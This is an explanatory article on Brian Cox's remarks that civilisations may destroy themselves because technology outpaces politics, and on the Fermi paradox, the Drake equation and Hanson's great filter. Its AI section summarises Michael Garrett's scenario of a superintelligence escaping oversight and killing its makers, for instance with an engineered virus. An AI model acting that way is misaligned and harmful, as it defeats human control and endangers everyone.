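# Brian Cox on the great filter: technology outpacing political institutions

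## What is the great filter, and what is it meant to explain?

Brian Cox is a British particle physicist at the University of Manchester who writes popular science books and presents BBC documentaries. He is the Royal Society's Professor for Public Engagement in Science, according to its profile *Professor Brian Cox CBE FRS*. Since at least 2016 he has suggested that civilisations may destroy themselves because their science and engineering grow faster than their ability to govern, and that this could explain why we see no sign of anyone else in the galaxy. The website Big Think quotes him as suggesting that it may not be possible to run a world that has the power to destroy itself.

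Cox considers that claim, the governance lag for short, only one possible answer. His usual guess is the rare-life answer, that complex life almost never evolves, so there were no other civilisations to die out.

### The Fermi paradox

Both answers respond to the Fermi paradox, which is that the galaxy is very old and has a great many planets, yet we have found no sign of other civilisations. In Thought Economics' *Brian Cox*, Cox says the Milky Way has something like 400 billion stars and perhaps 10 billion potentially Earth-like worlds, and is about 13 billion years old. The astronomer Joseph Silk gave a lower minimum in his 2017 lecture *Are We Alone In the Universe?*, of more than a billion Earth-sized planets at the right distance from a cool dwarf star for liquid water.

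The ages matter at least as much as the numbers. The planetary scientist Ian Crawford, in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026), takes the average rocky planet in the galaxy to be about 7 billion years old, compared with 4.5 billion for Earth. If technology takes about as long to evolve elsewhere as it did here, a typical civilisation should have a 2.5-billion-year head start on us. Yet there is no confirmed signal, artefact or other trace of a civilisation beyond Earth, an absence the astrophysicist David Brin called the Great Silence.

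The attribution of the paradox to the physicist Enrico Fermi is disputed. Fermi published nothing on the subject. He asked a question over lunch at Los Alamos, probably in the summer of 1950, and Eric Jones's *Where Is Everybody?* (1985) collects letters about it from his three surviving lunch companions. Robert Gray's *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016) traces the phrase "Fermi paradox" to 1977 and the argument to a 1975 paper by Michael Hart, who wrote "they are not here; therefore they do not exist". Gray thinks Fermi doubted that interstellar travel was feasible but never doubted that aliens exist.

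Gray seems right about who published what. Gray's case about Fermi's own view is weaker, because his extract from Herbert York's letter starts too late. In the full letter, York remembered Fermi working through the probabilities of Earth-like planets, life and humans, and how long high technology was likely to last. Fermi concluded that visitors ought to have come long ago and many times over, which is most of the paradox. York then recalled Fermi suggesting that nobody had come because interstellar flight is impossible, because it is never worth the effort, or because technological civilisation doesn't last long enough. So the idea that civilisations are short-lived may be as old as the question, though the evidence is a 34-year-old memory and York told Jones that he should probably discount that part.

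*Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016) argues, in reply to Gray, that the problem, whatever it is called, remains the central one for SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

### The Drake equation and L

The chain of probabilities that York remembered has a close relative. In 1961 the radio astronomer Frank Drake, who had recently run the first search for alien radio signals, needed an agenda for a small meeting at Green Bank, West Virginia. As Drake (2010) tells it, he listed what one would have to know to find life in space, saw that the items were independent of each other, and multiplied them together:

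N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

- N is the number of civilisations in the galaxy that we could detect now.
- R is the number of suitable stars that form each year.
- fp is the fraction of those stars that have planets.
- ne is the number of planets in each such system that could support life.
- fl is the fraction of those planets on which life actually appears.
- fi is the fraction of living planets on which intelligence evolves.
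- fc is the fraction of intelligent species that develop technology detectable from other stars.
- L is the average time, in years, for which such a civilisation stays detectable.

The SETI Institute's *Drake Equation* compares this to counting the students at a university by multiplying the number who enroll each year by the years each one stays. The first six factors correspond to yearly enrollment, and L corresponds to the length of stay. At Green Bank, the participants' best guesses for those six factors multiplied to roughly 1, which made N about equal to L. Otto Struve, the observatory's director, closed the meeting with a toast to the value of L, hoping it would prove very large. Drake later settled on an L of 10,000 years, and therefore 10,000 civilisations.

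Cox's rare-life answer makes fl or fi tiny, while the governance lag makes L small without changing either. Both lead to a low N, so a low N doesn't help us choose between them. L is also the hardest factor to estimate, because it depends on how civilisations behave and our own has been broadcasting at detectable power for less than a century.

Crawford considers a generous case in which one civilisation arises every year and each lasts 1,000 years (L = 1,000). About 1,000 would then exist at any moment, one for every hundred million stars. The nearest would probably be several thousand light-years away, and our radio searches could easily have missed it. A short L would therefore explain the lack of radio detections well, without requiring that few civilisations have ever existed.

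But the equation's N counts only the civilisations that exist now. Crawford points out that at a rate of one a year, about 10 billion would have appeared over the life of the galaxy. *Spacetime contactability in Galactic civilization networks* (2026) measures this as the ratio of all the civilisations that have ever existed to the number that coexist at one time. In Crawford's example the ratio is ten million. A short L explains why almost all of those civilisations are gone, but not why none of them left anything we have noticed.

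It also matters whether a fallen civilisation recovers. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulates civilisations that collapse and recover, sometimes repeatedly, so L reflects the share of time a civilisation is active rather than one unbroken stretch. If recovery is common, a political failure that wrecks a society for a few centuries makes little difference on a galactic timescale. The governance lag can explain the great filter only if collapses are permanent or keep recurring before any civilisation reaches the stars.

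### Self-replicating probes

Hart argued that a migrating civilisation would fill the galaxy in a few million years. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler replaced the colonists in Hart's argument with self-replicating probes, also called von Neumann machines after the mathematician John von Neumann. Such a probe travels to another star, copies itself from local material and sends the copies on to other stars.

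Suppose that each probe makes two new ones. After 39 doublings there are about 550 billion probes, more than one for every star in the galaxy by Cox's count. If each hop covers 10 light-years at one per cent of the speed of light, it takes 1,000 years, and we can allow another 1,000 years for building the copies. Thirty-nine generations would then take only 78,000 years, but no probe would be more than 390 light-years from home, and the galaxy is roughly 100,000 light-years across. Distance therefore limits the spread more than copying does. Crossing the whole disc takes 10,000 hops of 2,000 years each, or 20 million years, which is less than a fifth of one per cent of 13 billion years.

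Slower rockets would still have had enough time. Tipler's own estimate, for rockets of his day, was under 300 million years, a little over two per cent of the galaxy's age. At Voyager 1's speed of 17 kilometres per second, a crossing would take about 1.8 billion years, and the galaxy is old enough for seven such crossings.

The point most relevant to Cox in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) is that a single civilisation that decided to send such probes would have been enough. Even if it had died out a billion years ago, its machines would still be spreading. Self-destruction can therefore explain the absence of probes only if practically every civilisation destroys itself before launching any.

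Gray objects that all this rests on several speculations: that interstellar travel is feasible, that the galaxy would fill quickly, that Earth would be among the places settled, and that the settlement would last. He adds that we have hardly looked, since the targeted radio searches he cites covered only 800 stars and a small part of the spectrum. That is a good objection to arguments from the lack of signals, but a much weaker one to the argument from probes, because we can see without a radio telescope that Earth hasn't been taken over. We could well have missed a few small, quiet machines in the asteroid belt, though.

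### Hanson's great filter

The economist Robin Hanson put these pieces together in an essay, *The Great Filter* (1998). He started from the fact that no civilisation has set off a wave of colonisation that has reached us, and asked what that implies about the path such a civilisation would have to take. His list, which he did not mean to be complete, has nine steps:

1. the right star system
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
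3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. multi-celled life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. where we are now
9. a colonisation explosion

Biologists have plausible accounts of why the early steps from dead matter to a star-faring civilisation were not especially hard, and technological optimists have plausible accounts of why the last step shouldn't be. If every step had moderate odds, then with so many stars we should see many such civilisations. We don't, so at least one of these accounts must be wrong and at least one step must be very improbable. A step that almost nothing gets past is called a great filter.

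Hanson wanted to explain the silence of the whole observable universe, which is a larger problem than Cox's. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, go through his numbers, which cover about nine hard biological steps, the chance of a suitable star and planet, and the chance that a civilisation doesn't destroy itself. If each of these eleven has a probability of one in a hundred, the product is 10⁻²². There are around 10²² stars in the observable universe, so we should expect about one success, even though no single step is close to impossible.

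Hanson argues that the pace of evolution in Earth's fossil record is weak evidence of how hard the hardest steps were. His example is a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, where the locks would take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The person will nearly always fail. But in the rare cases when all five locks open within the hour, the last three take about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, so the hundred-hour lock looks no harder than the ten-hour one. Similarly, we are here to study the fossil record only because every step on Earth succeeded in time, so even very hard steps could appear to have taken a reasonable time.

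If the improbable step, or filter, lies in our past, we have been lucky and our prospects may be fine. If it lies ahead, worlds routinely reach our stage but almost none gets further, and we have no obvious reason to think ourselves an exception. In that case, Hanson (1996), in the mailing-list post *Re: The Great Filter*, put the chance of our descendants ever starting a wave of colonisation at about 1 in 10²⁰. He regards the discovery of aliens as bad news because the easier it was to get as far as we have, the more of the filter must remain. Wilman and colleagues add that a filter ahead of us should leave a galaxy with plenty of planets with life and very few signs of technology, which telescopes could check.

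The governance lag is a candidate for a filter ahead of us, while the rare-life answer puts the filter behind us. Hanson favoured a biological explanation. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that war or ecological disaster stops all but one in a million worlds at our stage, and noted that even this would leave most of the filter unexplained. That survival rate wouldn't solve Cox's smaller problem either. If all 10 billion of his Earth-like worlds produced a civilisation, 10,000 would survive, and any one of them could send out probes. Either far fewer than one in a million survive, or the rarity of life accounts for a good share of the filter, or both.

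### Who said it before Cox

Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan, in *Intelligent Life in the Universe* (1966), speculated that a technical civilisation either destroys itself within about a century of learning to communicate between the stars or learns to live with itself and lasts for an immense time. Sagan returned to the idea in the 1980s with William Newman. In a passage Hanson quotes, they argued that we will either destroy ourselves with nuclear weapons or shed our territoriality and aggression, and that the peaceful survivors would be the least likely to attempt galactic conquest. Hanson called such theories closer to wishful thinking than to social science. They would explain the silence only if nearly every civilisation followed one of those two paths, and he found no reason in Sagan and Newman's work to expect that.

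Other forerunners were concerned with Earth. In a Sunday Times interview about his book *On the Future*, the astronomer Martin Rees worried that new technologies will let small groups or even individuals do harm on a global scale, and that governments will have to trade liberty against security to stop them. Rees is partly concerned with policing, while Cox is mainly concerned with getting nations to cooperate. CSER, the Cambridge research centre Rees co-founded, has excerpted the interview.

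The biologist E. O. Wilson came closest to Cox's diagnosis. In a public conversation reported in Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson*, he said that humanity's real problem is that "we have paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology". Wilson was explaining human nature and made no claim about aliens, though his remark resembles the governance lag. When he repeated it in a Big Think interview, *What Is Human Nature?*, he named banks and religions as the medieval institutions.

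## What has Cox said, and how was it reported?

### Human stupidity, 2014

Cox has made a complaint like Wilson's, but more bluntly. In September 2014, shortly before the BBC showed his series *Human Universe*, he told Radio Times that "the biggest threat to civilisation is human stupidity". According to MailOnline's *'The biggest threat to civilisation is human stupidity'*, he was thinking of climate change, crop disease and asteroid impacts, and of how little world leaders were doing about them. He asked whether, if ours were the only planet with any meaning on it, we would really divide it into "autonomous regions" and spend a lot of money stopping them from invading each other. He said all this without hedging, but he was talking only about Earth.

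Cox makes the link to aliens in the book of the series, which he wrote with his colleague Andrew Cohen. In a passage that a reader has copied into Goodreads' *Human Universe Quotes*, he argues that we must overcome our division into hundreds of countries to deal with nuclear war, asteroids, climate change and pandemics. He adds that the fact this sounds hopelessly utopian "might provide a plausible answer to the Great Silence". The governance lag was therefore in print, as a possible explanation, two years before the interview that made it famous.

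Cox gave the rare-life answer as part of the same project. Cox and Cohen's *Human Universe* (2014) narrows the question "Are we alone?" to whether ours is the only intelligent civilisation in the Milky Way, because nobody could search the whole universe. SciFi Bloggers' *Is Brian Cox Small-Minded?* quotes him as saying on television that there is "only one advanced technological civilization in this galaxy", and that there has only ever been one. In the programme he put our existence down to two freak events, two cells merging into a complex one and the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

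Some outlets then reported that Cox thought humans were alone in the universe. Cox corrected them in a tweet that Champion (2014), writing in the Independent, calls angry. He said he had meant civilisations in the galaxy, not life in the universe.

### The Sunday Times interview, 2016

In autumn 2016, Cox had a new book out, *Universal: A Guide to the Cosmos*, written with fellow Manchester physicist Jeff Forshaw. He gave an interview to the Sunday Times, which probably published it on 9 October, since the Daily Mail carried his remarks that day. HuffPost UK's *Brian Cox Explains Why He Thinks We'll Never Find Aliens* reprints the main passages.

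Cox suggested that "one solution to the Fermi paradox" is that nobody can run "a world that has the power to destroy itself" when only global cooperation can prevent the destruction. He said it "may be" that science and engineering "inevitably" outgrow political expertise, leading to disaster, and that "we could be approaching that position". The hypothesis is strong, because "inevitably" allows no exceptions, but Cox was tentative about both whether it is true and whether we are nearing that point.

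These words come from reprints, not the Sunday Times original, so it is hard to know what question Cox was answering or whether he also gave the biological answer.

*Universal* probably doesn't make the argument, though Alwyn Edgar (2016) wrote that it does in *Where is Everybody?*, a column on a socialist website. In his account, Cox and Forshaw explain that civilisations develop terrible weapons and greenhouse gases but no political system able to handle them. However, the only words of Cox's that Edgar quotes are the ones from the Daily Mail, and other descriptions of the book suggest quite different contents. Kilburn's *UNIVERSAL*, a review for the British Astronomical Association, lists topics such as the ages of things, how to weigh the Earth and the universe, how far away the stars are, and general relativity. Publishers Weekly's *Universal* and Backreaction's *Book rant* (2017), a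 physicist's blog post, also describe a book about measurement and cosmology. All three reviewers could have missed a passing remark, but Edgar most likely mistook the interview for the contents of the book, so *Human Universe* is the better printed source for the argument.

### How the quotation travelled

HuffPost UK introduced Cox's words by saying he believes every alien civilisation is "destined to wipe itself out" soon after it appears. Cox had only raised this as a possibility, and he had not applied it to every civilisation. HuffPost UK credited its summary to the Sunday Times, so the overstatement may have started there. Nature World News (2016), which credited The Times, also wrote that aliens destroy themselves "shortly after their evolution", and added that mankind "will never succeed" in seeing alien life. Neither phrase is in the quotation.

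Other shared wording suggests that outlets were rewriting one another's stories or a common source. HuffPost UK, About Manchester and the Kenyan newspaper The Standard all introduce Fermi as "the physicist who built the first nuclear reactor". About Manchester also says Fermi concluded that we are alone in the galaxy, which isn't what his lunch companions remembered.

Several outlets reported that aliens had died out. The Standard's *Brian Cox says humans won't make contact with aliens* opens with the claim that they are "already extinct", according to Cox, and TweakTown reported that intelligent life forms are all dead. Seaburn's (2016) article was headlined *Scientist Says Aliens Destroyed Themselves and We Will Too*. Futurism quoted Cox without mentioning the Sunday Times, so its readers couldn't tell that the words came from an interview with another publication. Big Think wrote that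 Cox had "sided with" the extinction answer, though it later filmed him giving his own preference for the other one.

Some reports did not exaggerate Cox's claim. Hale (2016) wrote in *Brian Cox Explains Why We Haven't Seen Aliens Yet* that "there's a chance" aliens wipe themselves out through political turmoil. HuffPost's American edition said in *Maybe We Can't Find Space Aliens Because They Got Snuffed Out* that they "might". It also asked Seth Shostak, senior astronomer at the SETI Institute, who found it hard to imagine that all aliens wipe themselves out.

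Cox seems to have objected at the time. TweakTown stated that the aliens were dead, but noted a few paragraphs later that he had since said on Facebook that he believes other civilisations exist but are extremely rare. This is the rare-life answer, and he had to make much the same correction in 2014.

Later writers knew about both answers. A 2018 essay in the New Statesman called them two possible solutions and described the biological one as more comforting. Felton (2022) wrote in *Lonely Earth* that Cox had "speculated" about self-destruction in the past, which is roughly accurate.

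### Extinction or immortality, 2017

Cox made his firmest prediction in publicity for *Hard Sun*, a BBC drama series about an approaching apocalypse. He had advised its writer on how one might happen. In a copy of the BBC's *Interview with Professor Brian Cox* (2017), dated 27 December, he says the most likely outcome is that "we will wipe ourselves out by being stupid".

In the sentence before, though, he says that we are potentially the only civilisation in the galaxy. The two statements are compatible, because someone can think that our politics will probably kill us and still explain the absence of aliens by saying that there never were any. Much of the coverage makes sense only if every gloomy remark Cox makes about people is treated as a theory about extraterrestrials.

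Cox was much more cheerful in the South China Morning Post's *Why human race is 20 years away from guaranteeing its immortality*, an interview from about the same period. He said that if we can avoid "doing anything stupid" for the next 10 or 20 years, such as breaking the international order or having a war in the Pacific, we secure our future more or less forever. In his view, once we reach the Moon and Mars and start to use the solar system's resources, we become "essentially immortal as a civilisation", because we are no longer confined to one planet that we can damage.

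On this view, politics has to keep up with technology only until a civilisation has spread far enough that one disaster can't destroy it. It also implies that the present is unusually dangerous, because we already have the weapons but haven't settled a second planet. It's unclear how much safer a second planet would make us, since settlers would take their politics with them.

### The island of meaning

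In October 2021, at the launch of his BBC series *Universe*, Cox addressed the leaders about to meet at COP26, the United Nations climate summit in Glasgow. Mind Matters' *Physicist* (2021) quotes a newspaper report of his warning that humans might be the only intelligent beings in the galaxy, so destroying our civilisation could be a galactic disaster. He thought this was something "world leaders might need to know".

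He also recorded a video for the summit, for which he says he had one minute. According to his retelling in Upworthy, he argued roughly that meaning exists, since the universe means something to us, and that it is a property of living things and not of stars or rocks. He said that, as far as we can tell, Earth is the "only island of meaning in an ocean of 400 billion suns", so if we destroy it, we may eliminate meaning from the galaxy, potentially forever.

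When the wealth manager Cazenove Capital later asked him to repeat the message, he began with "It is possible" and said there might be one civilisation per galaxy on average. That possibility is enough to support the conclusion, because even a moderate chance that we are the only ones would make our survival matter beyond its effects on Earth.

Cox is not entirely clear about what would have to be lost for meaning to disappear. In *Human Universe* he dated the appearance of meaning to 3 or 4 million years ago, when our ancestors' brains became large enough for primitive culture. By that account, the end of humanity would be enough to eliminate it. If meaning is a property of living things in general, it might survive a nuclear war that killed all humans but not whales.

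Cox's most frequent argument for political cooperation depends on his guess that the rarity of life explains the Fermi paradox. If civilisations instead arose often and destroyed themselves because their politics lagged behind their technology, others would presumably follow ours, and meaning would return to the galaxy, if only for a few centuries at a time. The loss of Earth would still be terrible, but the argument would be weaker because that loss wouldn't be the end of meaning in the Milky Way.

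### The Big Think talk

Cox's fullest account of both answers is a filmed talk, Big Think's *Why alien civilizations may bloom and die unseen*. Ground News' *Why alien civilizations may bloom and die unseen* (2026) dates its release to 4 March 2026, but the recording is almost certainly older. Cox mentions the Glasgow summit as something that happened "recently", which suggests 2021 or 2022, and Big Think has also published a shorter cut of the same footage as *Why haven't we found aliens?*

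He considers several possible answers. Phone-sized alien probes could be in the solar system without our noticing. The distances may be too great. Advanced civilisations may choose to hide, though he finds this hard to believe given human history. Or civilisations may never overlap in time. Frank Drake, whom Cox once visited at home, compared them to a rare orchid he grew, which flowered for a day or two each year.

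Cox then turns to a great filter in our future. He sees nothing in the laws of nature that would keep us from the stars, and says the obstacle could be our own stupidity. Perhaps, he suggests, our scientific prowess "exceeds our political skill". A civilisation that has nuclear or biological weapons, or loses control of AI, may destroy itself because it is "just too difficult politically" to run a civilisation with that power. As evidence he cites the Cuban Missile Crisis, near-launches of nuclear weapons in the 1980s, and our failure to act together on climate change. He says it "might just be almost a law of nature" that things able to build an industrial civilisation are too stupid to reach the stars.

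This is the most forceful version of the governance lag that he has given, and a reporter who stopped watching there would have a headline. But he goes straight on to say that his favourite is the other filter. His guess, and he stresses more than once that it is a guess, is that we see no other civilisations in the galaxy because there aren't any and never have been. He gives biological reasons:

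- Life was present on Earth 3.8 billion years ago, but for the best part of 3 billion years there was nothing more complex than a single cell.
- The eukaryotic cell, the kind with a nucleus, makes up all plants and animals. As far as we can tell it evolved only once here, in what Cox calls a very unusual event.
- Getting from the first cell to a civilisation took about 4 billion years, which is nearly a third of the age of the universe. For all that time the Sun had to stay steady, and no supernova or impact could be bad enough to break the chain of life.

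Few planets may stay stable for 4 billion years, and the process may even have been quick on Earth. Cox remarks that if it typically takes three or four times as long, it would exceed the current age of the universe. Three times as long would be 12 billion years, which is less than the universe's age of 13.8 billion but leaves little time for stars and planets to form first. He expects microbes to be common but estimates that there is less than one civilisation per galaxy on average.

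He would be delighted to be wrong, partly because it would relieve us of some responsibility.

### The 2024 post

In June 2024 Cox appeared to change his mind about the Fermi paradox. He had posted on X in praise of the engineers who repaired Voyager 1 from billions of miles away, and some of the replies annoyed him. Upworthy's *Here's why Professor Brian Cox thinks we're yet to hear from aliens* (2024) quotes his response. "Until recently", he wrote, he had guessed that the answer lay in biology, but he was now "increasingly of the view" that civilisations are "inevitably crushed by the weight of knobheads shortly after inventing the internet".

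In *Professor Brian Cox explains why he thinks we still haven't heard from aliens*, Harker (2024) presented the idea that technology outpaces political institutions as Cox's explanation of the silence, and recalled that Cox had thought we might be alone in the galaxy. Upworthy treated it as satire, though its headline didn't.

The post was surely a joke about people who had irritated him. His later statements are the best evidence that he hadn't changed his mind. In Leach's *‘I’d be relieved if a spaceship landed in London’*, an interview from around October 2024, he again guessed that there are no other civilisations in the Milky Way. LADbible reported in February 2025 that he is kept awake at night by the fear that complex life is so rare that ours might be the only planet in the galaxy to have it. The Big Think talk was released in 2026, but it doesn't show what he thought after the post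 because he had probably recorded it well before then.

The pessimism behind the joke seems real, however. In the same interview with Leach he said "We're such idiots" and put our chances of surviving long enough to reach the stars at "perhaps quite low", which is close to what he told the BBC in 2017. So the post is fair evidence of how he rates humanity's prospects, but poor evidence of how he explains the Great Silence. It also puts the blame on fools on the internet, whereas the 2016 version put it on institutions that can't manage global dangers. Those two problems would call for rather different remedies.

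### Since 2025

Earnshaw (2025), in *Brian Cox explains why we haven't found aliens yet*, reported a YouTube clip in which Cox says that the ability to wreck a planet or destroy ourselves in war is a filter, and that "we're approaching it". He says we might not get through, and that this "would also be a solution to the Fermi Paradox". He says "also" because he is still adding to a list of answers.

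Later that year he was a guest on the podcast *The Futurists*, in an episode that Breaking Banks rebroadcast ahead of a September conference in Dubai. He said that if he is pessimistic about anything, it is that our technological, intellectual and creative abilities are "running ahead of our political abilities". His example was traffic control in orbit. A satellite passes over Britain in 15 or 20 minutes and is then above another country, so no country can manage the traffic alone. Climate change and pandemics are global in the same way, whatever anyone's politics.

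He called this "my worry" and didn't present it as an explanation for the absence of aliens. He said repeatedly that we don't know whether there is life elsewhere. He also returned to the hopeful theme of 2017, saying that if we get past the political problems, which he thinks can be solved, we "pretty much become immortal as a civilization" and have "the brightest of futures".

In 2026 Cox's old and new remarks circulated together. Big Think released its long cut in March, and in July Starlust published the familiar list of theories as a photo gallery. On 18 October LADbible published a new exclusive interview, *Brian Cox reveals his alien theory and why he thinks their existence* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Professor Brian Cox Reveals Why Finding Aliens Would Be a 'Weight off* (2026) appeared the next day with the same "weight off our shoulders" in its headline, and appears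 to be a rewrite of the LADbible piece.

The views in that interview weren't new. Cox guessed that microbes are common and that civilisations are rare because intelligence takes so long to evolve from single cells. He had already told Leach in 2024 that finding aliens would be "a weight off my shoulders". On self-destruction, he said only that he would like someone else to be nearby, so that "even if some idiot presses the wrong button" there would still be meaning somewhere.

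## Where does artificial intelligence come into it?

### The dangers Cox names

AI was a late addition to Cox's list of dangers. It is not among the dangers that MailOnline reported in 2014, or in the passage about the Great Silence in *Human Universe*. In the reprinted extracts from the 2016 Sunday Times interview, Cox doesn't name any technology.

Cox brought up AI at VMworld, a software company's conference in Barcelona, probably in 2018. Computer Weekly's *Professor Brian Cox discusses aliens and the risks of tech advances* is undated but links to news of a House of Lords report on AI published in April 2018. The panel was discussing whether anyone could build a general-purpose AI as intelligent as people, and Cox drew a parallel with the Fermi paradox. He said that perhaps "the challenges of knowledge" mean that civilisations don't last long enough. His two examples were nuclear weapons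 and AI, though he may well have chosen AI because the panel was about it.

In the Big Think talk, Cox lists AI third, after nuclear and biological weapons, and hedges it with a "maybe" and a "who knows?". He is firmer a minute or two later, when he puts AI and biological weapons among the threats that we seem "completely incapable of regulating". So he is surer that we can't govern AI than that it could destroy us, and he doesn't describe how it would do so. His argument that governance lags behind technology would be the same without AI, because it requires only a sufficiently destructive technology, and nuclear weapons already qualify.

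His more specific remarks about AI mostly concern what people delegate to it. At VMworld he recalled a meeting with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and said that letting algorithms make decisions has a moral component. Someone has to decide in advance whether a self-driving car protects its driver or a pedestrian, a dilemma human drivers rarely have to think through. The Portuguese foundation FFMS, which interviewed him, summarises him as warning of very serious risks if AI makes decisions for human beings, and as calling the chance of a conscious AI remote. This seems a little inconsistent with his comment at VMworld that he saw no reason in principle why we can't build an artificial brain. He may think such a brain is possible but far off, or that it needn't be conscious.

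Cox is also enthusiastic about AI. In the 2025 podcast that Breaking Banks rebroadcast, he gave its potential as one reason the future could be so good. The transcript doesn't mark the speakers, but Cox also seems to say that our societies are "pre-AGI", meaning that they took shape before artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. The speaker adds that they are almost pre-internet, since we can't yet deal with the effects of social media. This is the governance lag applied directly to AI, with no reference to aliens. The published summary credits Cox with wanting a global framework for "AGI alignment", which means getting such systems to pursue what people intend, but in the transcript that phrase interrupts a list he is giving, so the host probably said it.

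In a Guardian interview of April 2026, Cox was asked which science would see the most exciting developments in the next decade. He said that we don't know how powerful AI will become, which is "both exciting and potentially a problem".

### Garrett's version

Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer who also works at Manchester, treats AI as a full explanation of the Great Silence rather than one item on a list. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), he argues that civilisations develop superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, before they can live on more than one planet.

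Garrett describes two ways AI could kill its makers. Rival groups may build AI into their weapons and defences before it becomes superintelligent, and its speed may then escalate a conflict further than anyone intended, perhaps into nuclear war. Or a superintelligence may escape all oversight, come to treat its makers as a nuisance that uses up energy and space, and get rid of them, for instance with an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that merging with machines would save anyone, because a superintelligence would gain little from a slow and fragile biological partner.

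Settlements on several planets would help. If AI destroyed one, the others could survive and learn from the failure, and a civilisation could test dangerous systems on an isolated outpost. But progress in AI depends mainly on computing and data, while space travel is limited by energy, materials and a harsh environment. Garrett thinks superintelligence could be a few decades away and a self-sustaining settlement many decades or even centuries away. He therefore puts L at 100 to 200 years.

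He then applies the Drake equation. He sets the product of the three astronomical factors at 0.1, which he considers relatively well established, and the product of the three factors for life, intelligence and technology at another 0.1. On these figures, a new civilisation appears in the galaxy once a century. N, the number of detectable civilisations at any time, is about 0.01 L, where L is the number of years a civilisation stays detectable, so there are one or two. Large radio telescopes see only a small patch of sky at once, so it would not be surprising if they had missed these civilisations.

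Garrett says at the outset that he assumes other civilisations arise and that AI and then superintelligence follow early in their development. He also assumes the second 0.1, and acknowledges that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. If the product of those three factors were one in a million, a new civilisation would appear only every 10 million years. Even if each one lasted a million years, the galaxy would have none about nine-tenths of the time. This is the rare-life answer, and under it AI is hardly needed to explain why we see no other civilisations.

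The value of L is also an estimate, based on comparing two forecasts for Earth and assuming that events would happen in the same order everywhere. Garrett dates Earth's era of powerful broadcasting from about 1930, so if L is 100 to 200 years, we have between about four years and a little over a century left. As with any filter ahead of us, the pattern would also have to hold for nearly every civilisation, since one new civilisation a century adds up to 100 million over 10 billion years.

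Garrett is closest to Cox when he explains why nobody prevents the disaster. Governments know that adopting AI early can give them an edge over other countries, above all in defence. Their priorities differ, and some would bend even a comprehensive set of rules. AI researchers are scattered across the world, and the technology moves faster than any agreed framework. He concludes that regulation will be very difficult, "if not impossible". His explanation for the governance lag includes a cause that Cox doesn't mention in his remarks about AI, that a country that waits may lose out to others.

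The war fits Cox's argument well, since it is a political failure that AI speeds up. The rogue superintelligence fits less well, because even a perfectly united world could build one by mistake. Better politics would help only if somebody also knew how to make the machine safe.

### Why would the AI go silent?

A nuclear war could destroy the AI along with everyone else, but a superintelligence that killed its makers would survive and could go on to build, broadcast and travel. Garrett notes that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to space, and could spread through the galaxy even if the journeys were long. He takes the absence of any such civilisation as further support for a filter. But that filter would have to stop the machines as well as their makers, and war is the only cause he suggests.

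Cox has a version of the same problem. In the Big Think talk he imagines the self-replicating probe as "some kind of AI", and he finds the absence of such machines quite persuasive evidence that no civilisation ever got far enough to launch one. He also lists AI among the things that might end a civilisation, but he doesn't connect the two ideas. Nuclear and biological weapons leave no successor, whereas an AI could colonise the galaxy after killing us. It is the only danger on his list that could do so, which makes it the least convincing explanation for an empty galaxy.

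Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, says in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) that self-replicating probes need AI to work effectively, and that a filter that comes after their invention is irrelevant to the Fermi paradox. An AI catastrophe explains the silence only if it happens before anyone can launch a probe, and if the AI never launches one later. Ellery sees self-replication technology emerging on Earth within about a century of radio, and expects practical interstellar propulsion within half a century. If he is right, probes could come within the 100 to 200 years that Garrett allows. He works on self-replicating machines and may well be optimistic about them, but his point about the order of events doesn't depend on his dates.

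### Machines that die, stay at home or keep quiet

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, considers extinction through falling birth rates instead of a catastrophe. In this scenario, intelligent species invent medicine and contraception, choose to have fewer children and eventually die out, while machines take over more of their work. Dougan argues that we don't see the machines colonising the galaxy because they never become conscious. They remain tools and stop working once nobody is left to use them.

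Consciousness doesn't seem necessary. A probe has to find raw materials and copy itself, and it could do both without being aware of anything. Garrett's superintelligence needn't be conscious either. But the machines do have to be able to keep themselves running. Garrett allows that ordinary AI may need a biological civilisation to support it, though he finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would. An AI could therefore be powerful enough to wreck a civilisation but still too dependent on human engineers and power stations to outlast it. That would produce a real silence, but only if the danger struck nearly every civilisation before its machines could keep running without it.

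Another possibility is that the machines survive but have no reason to go anywhere. The astrophysicist Sergey Popov proposed something like this in May 2026 in the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant*. According to Ivliev's summary in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), civilisations become too complex for their members to steer, so they leave more of their large decisions to AI. If the urge to cross the galaxy comes mainly from prestige and romance, a rational AI will drop the project.

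In Popov's scenario nobody has to die. AI makes up for the political weakness that worries Cox by making decisions for people, which Cox warned against. So even if Popov is right about the silence, his argument doesn't support the governance lag as an explanation. His reasoning is also hard to apply to an AI that has killed its makers. If it killed them for their energy and space, as Garrett suggests, it would find far more of both beyond its own planet.

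Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, accepts that AI might have no interest in prestige but denies that it would therefore stay at home. What is rational depends on one's goals, and anyone who wants to survive has a reason to keep backups around other stars. He writes the condition as

pV > c

where V is the value that a civilisation puts on its long-term survival, p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would destroy everything in one place, and c is the cost of the backups.

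Ivliev estimates that c is tiny. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at one per cent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a large power station produces in half a day. There are roughly 10,000 target stars within 100 light-years, so one launch a year for 10,000 years would cover them all. The estimate leaves out the energy lost in the launch and the difficulty of stopping at the target star. Still, the energy needed could be a thousand times higher and remain small for a civilisation with industry in space.

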